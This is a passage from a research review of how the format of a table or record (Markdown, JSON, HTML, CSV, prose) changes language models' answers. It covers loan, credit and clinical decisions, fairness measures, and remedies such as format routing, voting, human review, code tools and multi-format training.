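Distance is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between Markdown, JSON and HTML in these tests. Missing labels are a separate problem, as the bare lists of values in Zhang, Ye and Zha's test showed.

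### Familiarity from training

A model may also read a format better because that format was more common in its training data. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the format changes after training. The paper's system adds a small trained component to Qwen3-4B, whose own parameters stay fixed. The component turns the tables into a graph of rows, columns and values, then summarises the parts relevant to the question in 96 vectors. Qwen3-4B receives these vectors along with the tables as text.

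The researchers trained the component with one serialization and then switched the text to Markdown or CSV. They also trained separate versions on Markdown and on CSV from the start. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Original format | Markdown, not trained on | Markdown, trained on | CSV, not trained on | CSV, trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructQA | 84.8 | 67.5 | 87.4 | 45.7 | 85.5 |
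| HiTab | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| MultiHiertt | 21.6 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| MMQA | 31.1 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

On StructQA, which tests whether a model understands a table's structure, switching to CSV lowered the score by 39 points, and training on CSV recovered the full loss. On MultiHiertt, training on the new format recovered only about half of the loss. On HiTab, switching to Markdown barely lowered the score, and training on Markdown gave a slightly lower score.

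Without the added component, Qwen3-4B scored only slightly lower on StructQA with CSV (20.7 percent) than with Markdown (21.9 percent). The component's design suggests that the mismatch came from training. The component builds its graph from the tables rather than from their text, so it should have supplied the same vectors in every format, but training had adjusted those vectors to work alongside one particular layout.

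These results are a good reason for companies to be cautious about training a model, or an addition to one, on documents in a single format. They are weaker evidence about familiarity acquired in a model's original training, because that training was the same in every condition. In McMillan's study, models made extra searches when they worked with an unfamiliar compact format. This also fits the familiarity explanation, but McMillan didn't test that explanation by training models.

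Evidence about the original training is mostly indirect. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, notes that large training collections draw on GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown, but that no precise public estimate of Markdown's share exists. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 Markdown features, such as headings and bullet points, in ten samples, so it had learned to write Markdown from its original training data. Freeburg did not test whether it read Markdown tables more accurately than tables in other formats.

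Familiarity is also too easy to use as an explanation once the results are known. *TeleTables* offers it as a possible reason both for HTML's lead in most models and for Markdown's lead in the Llama models. Without figures for how much of each format a model saw, the same argument could explain either result.

### Emphasis and attention

Headings, bold text and highlighting might help a model by directing its attention to the words they mark. This would work only if more attention to the right words produced better answers.

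Wang, Qin and colleagues found some support for a link between attention to the answer cell and accuracy. They selected 200 questions that required looking up a cell and recorded which 20 cells received the most attention in the middle layers. When those cells included the answer, Llama-3.1-8B was right 65.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2 percent. When the models were wrong, the answer was missing from those cells in 52.8 percent of cases for Llama and 74.4 percent for Qwen. But a model might attend to a cell because it has already identified it as relevant, so the correlation doesn't show that drawing attention to a cell would correct the answer.

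In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. In the Llama-based models, blocking the last quarter did little harm. The test shows that models need to attend to the table in the earlier layers, but not that they would benefit from attending to it more.

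Attention can also change without a matching change in accuracy. Attention was spread more widely with HTML than with Markdown, but accuracy hardly changed. With Markdown, reasoning step by step raised the accuracy of Table-R1-7B, a model trained for tables, from 69.8 to 82.3 percent, and attention to the table rose as well. But when the researchers counted only the tokens of the final answer, attention to the table in the middle and late layers was slightly lower with reasoning than without. They suggest that the model was by then relying on its own written reasoning instead of the table.

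Neither the HTML comparison nor the reasoning test included cells marked as important, so the effect of emphasis is still a conjecture. Zhao and colleagues found a modest gain from adding labels to coloured text, but the labels described in words what the colour meant, which could help for reasons unrelated to attention.

### Inside models whose answers changed

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked inside three models for the point where a small change to the input begins to alter the answer. They took 677 school mathematics problems and either replaced the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars" and "60%" to "60 percent". They did not change document formats, but rewriting numbers is closer to a format change than replacing names is, since a document converter can also rewrite a currency sign.

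They counted a flip only when a right answer became wrong. To find where two versions of a problem diverged, they used the *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into the token it would predict at that stage. They then tried *activation patching*, which copies the internal state from the original problem into the run on the altered one, at the tokens that differ, to see whether the right answer returns.

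| Model | Flips, new names (%) | Flips, new number style (%) | First divergence, flipped (layer) | First divergence, not flipped (layer) | Restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

In all three models, the two versions of a problem diverged about two layers earlier when the answer flipped than when it didn't. But this comparison combines name changes with number changes. Number changes caused about twice as many flips, and if they also cause earlier divergence, the type of change could explain part of the two-layer gap.

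The patching results differ far more between models. In Llama-3-8B, putting back the original state at a single layer usually restored the answer, so the fault passed through a narrow part of the network. In the other two models, this almost never worked. Han and colleagues conclude that the same kind of failure can have different internal causes in different models. If this also holds for document formats, there may be no single explanation for why models lose accuracy when the format changes.

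Finding the fault did not make it easy to fix, because patching requires the original problem, which a deployed system doesn't have. The repairs were tested on three small models that are old as of late 2026. The best repairs that didn't need the original problem corrected 12.2 percent of the failures in Llama-3-8B, 7.2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2 percent in Mistral-7B.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

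None of these studies varied one cause while holding the others fixed. An experiment could do so with a set of flat tables and questions, starting with file handling. Researchers would give one model the same text twice, once as an uploaded file and once pasted into the prompt. If CSV did badly only as an upload, the file handling would be at fault. If it did equally badly both ways, the model would be the more likely cause.

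The rest of the experiment would use pasted text, so that file handling could not interfere. To separate distance from syntax, researchers could write each table in four ways. With the tablet columns of the dosage table, these would be:

```
Markdown, names once
| Patient | Start | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50 | 200 |
| Child | 25 | 100 |

Markdown, names in every row
| Patient: Adult | Start: 50 | Max: 200 |
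| Patient: Child | Start: 25 | Max: 100 |

JSON, names once
{"columns":["Patient","Start","Max"],
 "rows":[["Adult",50,200],["Child",25,100]]}

JSON, names in every row
[{"Patient":"Adult","Start":50,"Max":200},
 {"Patient":"Child","Start":25,"Max":100}]
```

If distance from the header is the problem, repeating the names should help in both Markdown and JSON, and help more as tables grow. If the syntax matters, one of the two should give more reliable answers whether or not the names repeat. A version with neutral filler in place of the repeated names would show how much the extra length reduces reliability.

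To test whether familiarity matters, researchers could invent two table syntaxes, train one copy of an open model on each, and test both copies on both syntaxes. If exposure is the cause, each copy should do better on the syntax it was trained on. To test emphasis, they could compare accuracy when the cell containing the answer is bold, when an unrelated cell is bold, and when nothing is bold. If emphasis influences answers, accuracy should be higher in the first case than with the unmarked table, and probably lower in the second. Researchers would need to run each version several times to measure how much its results vary between identical runs.

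## Evidence from medicine, credit and other decisions about people

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with a known answer, such as a number in a table. Lenders and hospitals may also use models to make judgements, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient can safely stay at home. If a change in format changes the answer, the result can be a refused loan or a missed illness. But studies in these fields often reword a record as well as reformat it, and many of the models they test do the task poorly in any format.

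### Loan applications written in seven ways

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Eight were versions of Meta's LLaMA-3 and Google's Gemma-2, each in two sizes, with and without training to follow instructions. The other two were FinMA models specialised in finance. Each model judged from an applicant's details whether they were likely to repay. The table shows an invented applicant in each format.

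| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 45, sex: male, loan duration: 24 months} |
| List | One line per field, such as "- age: 45" |
| HTML, LaTeX | A table with the field names in a header row |
| GReaT | age is 45, sex is male, loan duration is 24 months |
| Text | The age is 45. The sex is male. The loan duration is 24 months. |
| LIFT | A 45-year-old man wants a loan for 24 months. |

The first four formats differ almost entirely in markup. GReaT and Text add linking words, and LIFT rewrites the record as ordinary prose. For the prose versions, the researchers also corrected misspelt field names, such as "xperience" and "relatnshp" in the Ghanaian data, so a better score with LIFT could come from the clearer names rather than the sentence form.

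The researchers compared the models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, trained on 80 percent of the applications. With JSON, no language model beat it. Many either approved everyone or refused everyone, and most did no better than a rule that always gives the same answer. With other formats, a few combinations did slightly better than the regression, such as GReaT on the Ghanaian data and List or Text on the German data. LIFT gave LLaMA-3-70B its best result on the Ghanaian data but did not help consistently elsewhere. Adding two to eight worked examples to the prompt improved F1 by 4.9 to 59.6 percent, and the formats then differed only modestly.

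Part of the format effect may come from the scoring. The researchers counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's decision, and Hua and colleagues found that this kind of rule can exaggerate sensitivity. The paper also reports averages, so it does not show how many applicants would have received a different decision in another format.

### Gaps between men and women

Azime and colleagues report that GReaT and LIFT gave higher F1 scores but wider gaps between men and women. One of their measures, *equality of opportunity*, compares approval rates for men and women among applicants who should be approved according to the data. A gap of 0.10 means the rates differ by 10 percentage points. The table gives some of the gaps with JSON, and the sign of each gap shows which sex had the higher rate.

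| Method | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-27B, trained to follow instructions | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random guesses ignored gender, yet they produced gaps twice as large as any model's. The groups were small. The German test set had 200 applicants, and if 40 of them were women who deserved approval, changing four decisions about them would move the gap by 0.10. The researchers found differences of just over 0.10 with some formats when they added eight examples, but these could therefore be due to chance.

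A gender gap of zero isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a model that gives every applicant the same answer would also have no gap. LLaMA-3-8B's zeros are consistent with this. If a change of format leads such a model to distinguish between applicants, its accuracy and its gender gap can both increase, which may explain some of the trade-off the researchers describe.

Another problem with the Ghanaian results is that the reference answer is whether the bank granted the loan, so a model that matched it perfectly would repeat any discrimination in the bank's decisions. The data comes from earlier research on gender discrimination in bank lending.

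### One credit record, two verdicts

In their tests of commercial workflows, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give an example of a decision that changed with the file format. The record described a married man of 50 whose credit card account had been inactive for five months, with one late payment in six months. Given the Markdown file, the Google workflow predicted that he would default, with a stated confidence of 80 percent. The reasons in its output were the late payment and his unpaid balance. Given the JSON file, it predicted that he would not default, with a stated confidence of 95 percent. The reasons were now his age, sex and marital status, along with the fact that he had paid late only once.

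The paper does not report whether the man defaulted, so either answer could be correct. The JSON answer is troubling even if it is correct, because a lender could struggle to defend a decision that cites someone's sex and marital status, whatever actually influenced the model.

The case is typical in one respect and unusual in another. In the Google workflow, at least two of the four formats led to different decisions in 91.60 percent of the credit card cases, the highest rate in the study. Randomness alone can't easily explain this. Suppose that every answer was a yes or a no and that format had no effect. Four answers would disagree most often if each were a coin toss:

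```
1 − 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.875
```

Even then, only 87.5 percent of cases would be inconsistent. Each case was one round of tests on one client, and with 750 cases the excess of 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Some formats must have pushed the workflow towards "yes" and others towards "no".

The cited evidence shifted less often, differing between formats in only 14.40 percent of the Google workflow's credit card cases. In at least 77 percent of cases, therefore, the decision changed but the kinds of fact cited stayed similar enough to pass the study's lenient test. For most clients, the format seems to have changed how the workflow assessed risk without shifting its cited evidence toward personal characteristics.

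The researchers calculated accuracy only for the two medical datasets, although the credit card data records who defaulted. Their results therefore show that the workflow was unreliable, but not which format a bank should have used.

### A disparity score with a ceiling

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also measured whether some formats widen the differences between social groups. For each format, they calculated the rate of "yes" decisions in every group, then subtracted the lowest rate from the highest to get a gap. Their Format Disparity Score compares that gap with the gaps in the other formats:

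```
score = (gap in this format − average gap) / standard deviation of the gaps
```

The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The highest reported score is 2.00, for CSV on combinations of age and job in the Construct dataset. The paper calls this a substantial disparity.

The score can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure the size of a gap. Suppose the gap is 1 percentage point in three formats and 2 points in the fourth. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the fourth format scores 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73. If the gap in the fourth format is 61 points instead, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 25.98, so the score is 45 / 25.98, also 1.73.

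With n formats, the highest possible score is √(n − 1), which a format reaches whenever all the others have equal gaps. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues write that the other formats had identical decision rates for the age and job groups, so CSV would have reached this maximum however small its own gap was.

The reported score of 2.00 also doesn't fit the four formats the paper names, which would limit the score to 1.73, or to 1.50 with the sample standard deviation. A score of 2.00 is exactly the limit for five formats. Results for Excel files, which the study otherwise excluded, may have remained in this calculation, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

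Another difficulty is that dividing 250 records by both age and job can leave only a few people in some groups, and in a group of ten, one changed decision moves the rate by 10 percentage points. CSV also wasn't always the worst format, since the largest score the researchers point out on DiscrimEval was for plain text. To judge whether format made any workflow less fair, readers would need the gaps in percentage points, the group sizes and the variation between reruns.

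### Reading a patient's measurements

Medical questions with exact answers are easier to test. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, used emergency department records from 200 patients, with measurements such as temperature, heart rate and blood pressure. They wrote each patient's measurements in three ways: as a list of JSON-like records, in a fixed sentence, and in wording taken from real clinical notes, with the original numbers replaced by the patient's own.

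The researchers asked 17 models four kinds of question. Some required finding one value, and others required a calculation. Comparison questions asked, for example, when a patient's heart rate first rose above a limit, and counting questions asked how many records met a condition. The paper gives a total of 1,624 questions, but its breakdown adds up to 1,424. The table shows accuracy in percent on the two harder kinds.

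| Model | Comparison, records | Comparison, sentences | Comparison, notes | Counting, records | Counting, sentences | Counting, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7 | 95.0 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 94.3 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 63.2 |
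| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 15.9 | 29.9 | 20.9 |

For the first three models, switching from records to fixed sentences changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 14 points on both kinds of question. The switch changed little besides the format, and the results fit the view that stronger models are less sensitive to format.

Notes lowered the scores of the four stronger models by 11 to 17 points, but the notes differed in more than format. They abbreviated the names of measurements and sometimes lost content by leaving out units. For example, "blood pressure 120/70 mmHg" might become "BP 120/70". When the researchers made such changes one at a time to the fixed sentences, abbreviations and missing units caused most of the counting errors. Changing the order of the measurements or the punctuation between them, the only changes purely of format, made almost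 no difference.

The notes averaged 1,480 tokens and the records 745, but length alone probably doesn't explain the loss. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on health records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B scored 96.6 percent on the shortest quarter of those records and 92.6 percent on the longest quarter. That 4-point drop is smaller than the 14 points the model lost on comparison questions in the notes. The task in that study was to retrieve information, though, and extra length may do more harm when a question involves every record.

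A small error rate also grows when a question needs many values. GPT-5 found the right value in 98.75 percent of the single lookups in notes, so it missed about one in 80. If a question requires ten such lookups and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

```
1 − 0.9875¹⁰ = 0.118
```

Not every misread value changes the final answer, but a model that seems almost perfect at reading notes can still be unreliable at tracking a patient over time.

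Some errors may have been in the notes themselves. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found faults in 4, such as a value assigned to the wrong measurement. One faulty entry can spoil a comparison across a patient's whole history, so these faults could account for part of the loss.

Using a medical model did not prevent the drop in accuracy from records to notes. UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for medicine, found single values 89.6 percent of the time in records but only 66.3 percent of the time in notes. The original Llama model scored 95.0 percent on records and 88.8 percent on notes.

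### Predicting what will happen to a patient

As with the loan decisions, models often predict patient outcomes so poorly that the format can make little difference. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) tested whether small models could predict deaths among people with heart failure. Given the data as raw variables, Mistral-7B predicted that everyone would survive and had an F1 of 0. When the variables were written as sentences, its F1 rose to 19.42 out of 100.

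The large apparent improvement came mostly from the model switching from predicting survival to predicting death, and a doctor would have learned almost nothing from its predictions in either format. After the change of format, it identified 88 percent of the deaths, but only 11 percent of its warnings were correct. If 10.8 percent of the patients died, a program that predicted death for everyone would have an F1 of 19.5.

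In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested four models on intensive care records written in five formats: comma-separated, JSON, LaTeX, template sentences and a narrative. The first three differ mainly in markup, but the last two also change the wording. They averaged the results over seven outcomes, such as death in hospital and kidney injury. The comma-separated format worked best for OpenAI's o3-mini, JSON for Qwen3-235B and the narrative for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Qwen3-235B, JSON beat the comma-separated format by up to 0.064 on measures that run from 0 to 1.

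The researchers conclude that large commercial models perform better with comma-separated data and large open models with JSON. But they tested only one model in each category, so the study can't show whether other models in that category would behave the same way. Conventional statistical methods outperformed the language models on almost every outcome, typically by 10 to 20 percent, which is a larger difference than the choice of format made.

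In two other health benchmarks, the effect of format also depended on the task. In *EHRStruct* (2025), describing records in ordinary language helped with some reasoning about the data, but no format consistently helped with questions that required medical knowledge. *HEARTS* (2026) gave two models measurements over time as a file, as text or as an image. When Grok 4.1 Fast filled gaps in a patient's glucose readings, it scored 0.98 with a file or text and 0.73 with an image. Llama 4 Maverick scored between 0.93 and 0.99 with all three.

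### When people read the rewritten case

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. The study started with 100 written descriptions of patients. Two copies of GPT-4 acted out each case as a conversation between doctor and patient, and GPT-4 then summarized the patient's replies. The models and students decided whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or other resources.

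With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30 percent more often and allocated resources about 20 percent less often. The models' average recommendations stayed much the same.

This does not meet the condition of content equivalence, although the researchers call it a format change. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, in one sentence of everyday language, and the conversation ended once the doctor was confident of a diagnosis. Any symptom or test result that did not come up in the conversation was also missing from the summary. The researchers suggest that lost information may have made patients seem less ill. If so, the students were right to change their advice, and the models' consistency could be a fault.

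The models' answers also had little room to change. In the paper's experiments on patients' gender and writing style, the models almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended tests. If they were equally cautious here, they could miss much of the information about a patient and still give the same answer.

Some of the students' apparent inconsistency was disagreement between different people, because no student saw two versions of the same case. Even students who read the same original description agreed only modestly. Disagreement among students who read the same version could serve as a rerun baseline, but the reported rates of change do not subtract it. Disagreement alone would not explain why the advice moved towards home care on average, so the summaries probably did influence the students. Rewriting could therefore affect care in a hospital where a model writes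 summaries for doctors, even if no model makes the decision.

### Contracts, statutes, insurance policies and tax tables

None of the experiments described so far gave a model the same contract, statute, insurance policy or tax table in several equivalent formats. *Confidently Wrong* found large changes in GPT-5.4's legal classifications, but it varied the prompt, not the format of the legal text. Zhao and colleagues' study of marked obligations in company policies comes closest, but it concerns information lost in conversion.

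Results from other fields are only a partial guide, because layout can determine what a legal text means. Take this invented insurance clause:

```
The insurer will pay if the customer
    (a) reported the loss within 30 days, or
    (b) was in hospital at the time,
and had paid the premium.
```

The last line starts at the left margin, so it applies to both (a) and (b). If a converter keeps every word but removes the indentation and line breaks, the clause ends "or (b) was in hospital at the time, and had paid the premium", which is ambiguous. A reader could then conclude that a customer who reported the loss promptly is covered without having paid.

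Tax tables are more like the tables in earlier tests. The same income may fall in different bands for single and married people, so a model has to link each rate to both a row and a column heading. *TeleTables* suggests that the choice among current text formats would make little difference to a simple lookup if the table reached the model intact. It does not show how often a model would apply the right rate when the answer also depends on an exception in a footnote and a definition twenty pages earlier.

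### Laboratory results and harm in use

All of this evidence comes from experiments on old loan applications, stored hospital records, exam cases and survey answers. No one's loan or treatment depended on the results, and none of the studies documents a case in which a change of format harmed someone.

Such harm would be hard to notice. An applicant sees one decision, made from one version of the file, and cannot know that another version would have led to a different result. A lender would notice only if it processed the same application twice or compared decisions across formats.

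The risk also depends on whether an organisation uses one format or several. If a bank converts every application to JSON, two applicants with identical records are likely to be treated alike, although the choice of JSON may make the bank stricter or more lenient with everyone. But a bank might receive online applications as JSON while its branch staff upload CSV files. If older people apply in branches more often, any difference in the model's decisions between the two formats would affect some age groups more than others, even if the model ignored age.

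## Remedies and what they have been shown to do

A bank that receives loan applications as both JSON and CSV can convert them all to one format before the model processes them. It can also run each application through the model several times and compare the answers, have the model use code for calculations, or train a model on mixed formats. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, but rarely on documents.

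### Converting every file to one format

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call the first remedy *format routing*. They measured how well a workflow did a task in each format, then converted every incoming file to the format that gave the best results. For the OpenAI workflow, for example, they converted medical exam questions from CSV to Markdown. They compared routing with *majority voting*, which processes a file three times in its original format and takes the most common decision.

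Both remedies were tested on MedQA and Construct. The table gives the share of cases that broke each relation before any remedy, calculated from the paper's results, and the reduction in percentage points.

| Relation broken | Before (%) | Reduction with voting | Reduction with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision differs | 44.30 | 7.08 | 44.21 |
| Evidence differs | 18.23 | 0.00 | 18.23 |
| Stability differs | 53.37 | 53.37 | 48.83 |

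Routing removed nearly all the inconsistent decisions, mostly because it converts every file to Markdown. The four versions of an application become identical, so their answers can differ only through randomness. A workflow that got every answer wrong would improve just as much on this measure. Voting also removes measured instability by merging three decisions into one, which leaves no repeated decisions to compare.

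On MedQA, routing cut the Alibaba workflow's inconsistent decisions from 41.96 to 0.09 percent. But about 25 percent of cases still failed the stability test, presumably because repeated runs in the chosen format gave different decisions. If so, four separate uploads would have disagreed far more often than 0.09 percent of the time, so the researchers may have used a single answer for all four copies. Two people who upload the same file could still get different decisions after routing.

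On Construct, the OpenAI workflow's accuracy rose from 69.93 percent with CSV to 98.67 percent with Markdown, a gain of 28.74 points (95 percent confidence interval 22.00 to 36.00). Plain text did as well as Markdown, so switching to Markdown would greatly help anyone who uploads CSV files but not someone who already uploads plain text.

Based on the paper's accuracy figures, routing would raise accuracy by 8.3 points on average if uploads were split evenly among the four formats. The gain would range from 0.5 points for the Google workflow on MedQA to 15.1 for the Alibaba workflow on Construct. Converting everything to plain text, without calibration, would gain 6.3 points, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the worst formats rather than finding the best one.

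The 8.3 points may also be slightly too high. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of cases for choosing the format, and choosing it on the same cases used to measure accuracy favours formats that did well by luck. For example, CSV was the most accurate format for the Alibaba workflow on MedQA, but it beat plain text by only about four questions in 250.

Converting a file takes little work, but calibration takes more. Testing 250 cases three times in four formats takes 3,000 runs for each workflow and task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues warn that the best format may change when the model, workflow or task changes.

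*OfficeQA Pro* found that HTML tables gave better results than Markdown for 7 of 11 agents, including both Gemini Pro versions, and no GPT model did worse with HTML. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. A company that moved from Claude to GPT might therefore also need to change its table format.

Routing can't restore anything that an earlier converter has lost, so colour and other visual cues need to be labelled when the text is first extracted from the original file. Routing also adds its own conversion, which can lose information, for example by flattening nested JSON into CSV.

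### Voting over repeated runs

The effect of voting on inconsistent decisions varied widely. On MedQA, it reduced them by 21.71 points in the Anthropic workflow but increased them by 4.27 points in the Alibaba workflow. Voting helps when errors are random and the right answer is the most common one. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three runs are right is:

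```
p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

p = 0.70 gives 0.78
p = 0.40 gives 0.35
```

Voting therefore makes matters slightly worse when a format usually leads to the wrong answer, and it triples the cost of every document.

The votes can also come from different formats. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk, et al., 2025) tested this with prompt templates on ten tasks. Voting reduced the average format spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, while average accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. For smaller models, the researchers instead averaged answer probabilities across templates, which lowered accuracy because one bad template can distort an average more easily than a vote. These tests changed the layout of prompts, not the format of documents.

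### Sending disagreements to a person

When a model's answers differ between formats, a workflow can pass the case to a person instead of settling it by vote. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested whether such disagreement is a useful warning. Voss presented each table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The tests used five models from 2024 and 2025 and two sets of questions about tables.

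Accuracy was above 85 percent when all four answers agreed and below 40 percent when fewer than three did. Checking agreement was far more useful than asking the models to rate their confidence. On questions about Wikipedia tables, GPT-4o's confidence ratings averaged 99.5 percent, but its answers were right 76.2 percent of the time.

However, the format changes may not be why the method works. Voss also ran the same prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how often the answers agreed. The table compares the methods on TableBench, the harder set. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

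| Model | Model's stated confidence | Agreement across four formats | Agreement across five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.828 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.852 | – |

Simple reruns did better than format changes on all three models that Voss tested both ways, though they used one more call per question. On the Wikipedia tables, the two methods were about equal for Llama. Combining them raised Llama's score on those tables to 0.819, compared with 0.742 for reruns alone, which suggests that each method catches some errors the other misses. But the combination used nine calls, and nine reruns might have narrowed the gap.

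Human review could be the largest cost. Llama's answers to questions about the Wikipedia tables had an average agreement of 0.866 across formats. Since agreement on a question can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, an organisation that sent every disagreement to a person would have to review between 18 and 54 percent of these questions. It could review only the questions where fewer than three formats agree, but would then accept more errors. Voss did not test how many errors human reviewers would catch.

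*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a similar procedure for moderating online posts. The system processes each post in plain English and in a version that mixes languages, and sends the post to human review if the two versions lead to different actions. This suits moderation because the system already has a review queue, which a bank or hospital might have to create.

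Agreement between formats does not guarantee a right answer. In Voss's results, up to 15 percent of unanimous answers were wrong. *TableSeek* (2026), a study of searching large collections of tables, found that one common search method's performance varied little between formats, largely because it was poor in all of them. Zhang, Ye and Zha cite a 2026 finding by Ganesh and colleagues that a model's uncertainty identifies questions whose answers change with the prompt, but not questions the model gets wrong.

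Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the versions share. In the Gujarat accounts, a converter turned an interest rate of 11.00 percent into 1100. If a workflow made its Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV versions from that text, all four would contain the wrong rate, and the model would probably repeat it each time. Reviewers therefore need the original file, and they also need to check some cases where all the answers agree.

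An option that takes less computation is to put several formats in one prompt, which uses more tokens but needs only one answer. *TeleTables* found modest gains from combining two formats, but adding Markdown to HTML and JSON changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.8 points while raising the average length from 2,117 to 2,824 tokens. This approach also removes the chance to use disagreement between answers as a warning.

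### Calculating with code

A model can write a short program that finds or calculates the answer instead of reading it from the table. Tian and colleagues favour this approach because the code is executable and a person can trace how it produced the answer. Using a program may also reduce the effect of format, because once it has loaded a table correctly, it no longer matters whether the file used commas or tags.

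For the dosage table, the program could be a single line of Python:

```
doses.loc["Adult", ("Tablet (mg)", "Max")]
```

This line looks up the adult row and the "Max" column under "Tablet (mg)". It returns 200 from the HTML version because pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, copies a merged heading into every column it covers. In the CSV version, pandas gives the blank heading a name beginning with "Unnamed", so the same line stops with an error. The format still affects the result, although an error is safer than the wrong dose.

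*ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025) describes a system that returns failed code and its error message to the model, which can correct the code up to twice. This helps when the code crashes, but not when it runs without an error on the wrong column.

According to *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026), a model that writes all its code in one attempt often fails on complex questions because the right code depends on the data. Code that averages a column, for example, has to handle missing values correctly whether they appear as blanks, zeros or "n/a". The model has to inspect part of the table first, and the format could influence how it interprets that part.

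Code also doesn't correct bad data. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) tested three systems on 154 cases with errors in the tables. Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly, and the effect was uncertain. Giving the systems repaired tables instead of marked ones raised accuracy by 39.0 to 59.1 points. So models that can write code may still mishandle a bad value, even when it is marked. If a converter has misplaced a decimal point, fixing the table is likely to help much more than adding a warning.

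*SleuthBench* (2026) gives models only a Python tool for tables of 1,000 rows, on the grounds that models are unreliable at finding cells and rows by themselves. It cites 2024 work for this, but newer models do much better on simple lookups. The benchmark's tasks require finding patterns hidden in the data and remain difficult even with code.

None of these studies measured how often a model with a code tool changes its answers when given the same table in different file formats. The best available evidence is discouraging, because the OpenAI workflow that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested already used a code tool to extract files and still had a large loss of accuracy with CSV.

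### Training on several formats

Seleznyov and colleagues tested whether models learn to ignore formatting when they are trained on the same task in many prompt layouts. They trained a small set of added parameters for each of eight small open models. Accuracy improved considerably, but compared with ordinary prompts, the spread in accuracy between layouts fell significantly for only one model. It rose for another and did not change significantly for the other six.

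*Batch calibration*, which needs no training, reduced the spread for six of the eight. It adjusts for a model's general preference for certain answers by subtracting each answer's average log-probability over a batch of cases. The method assumes the answers are fairly evenly distributed, and its results worsened most when one answer made up 90 percent of cases, as could happen with rare diseases or loan defaults. It also requires the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

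A larger comparison, published in September 2026, was more favourable to training. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. Each dataset came with several prompt templates. Training on several templates usually gave better results than training on one, but the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 percent of performance.

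The simplest method, using only one template in each small batch of training examples, was also the most reliable. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst templates from 0.210 to 0.363. When a batch contained every template for the same example, the templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Llama-3.1-8B, which was already less sensitive, gained little, and several methods lowered its score on the worst templates.

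The scores measured how closely an answer's wording matched a reference, so harmless differences in wording may account for part of the remaining gap.

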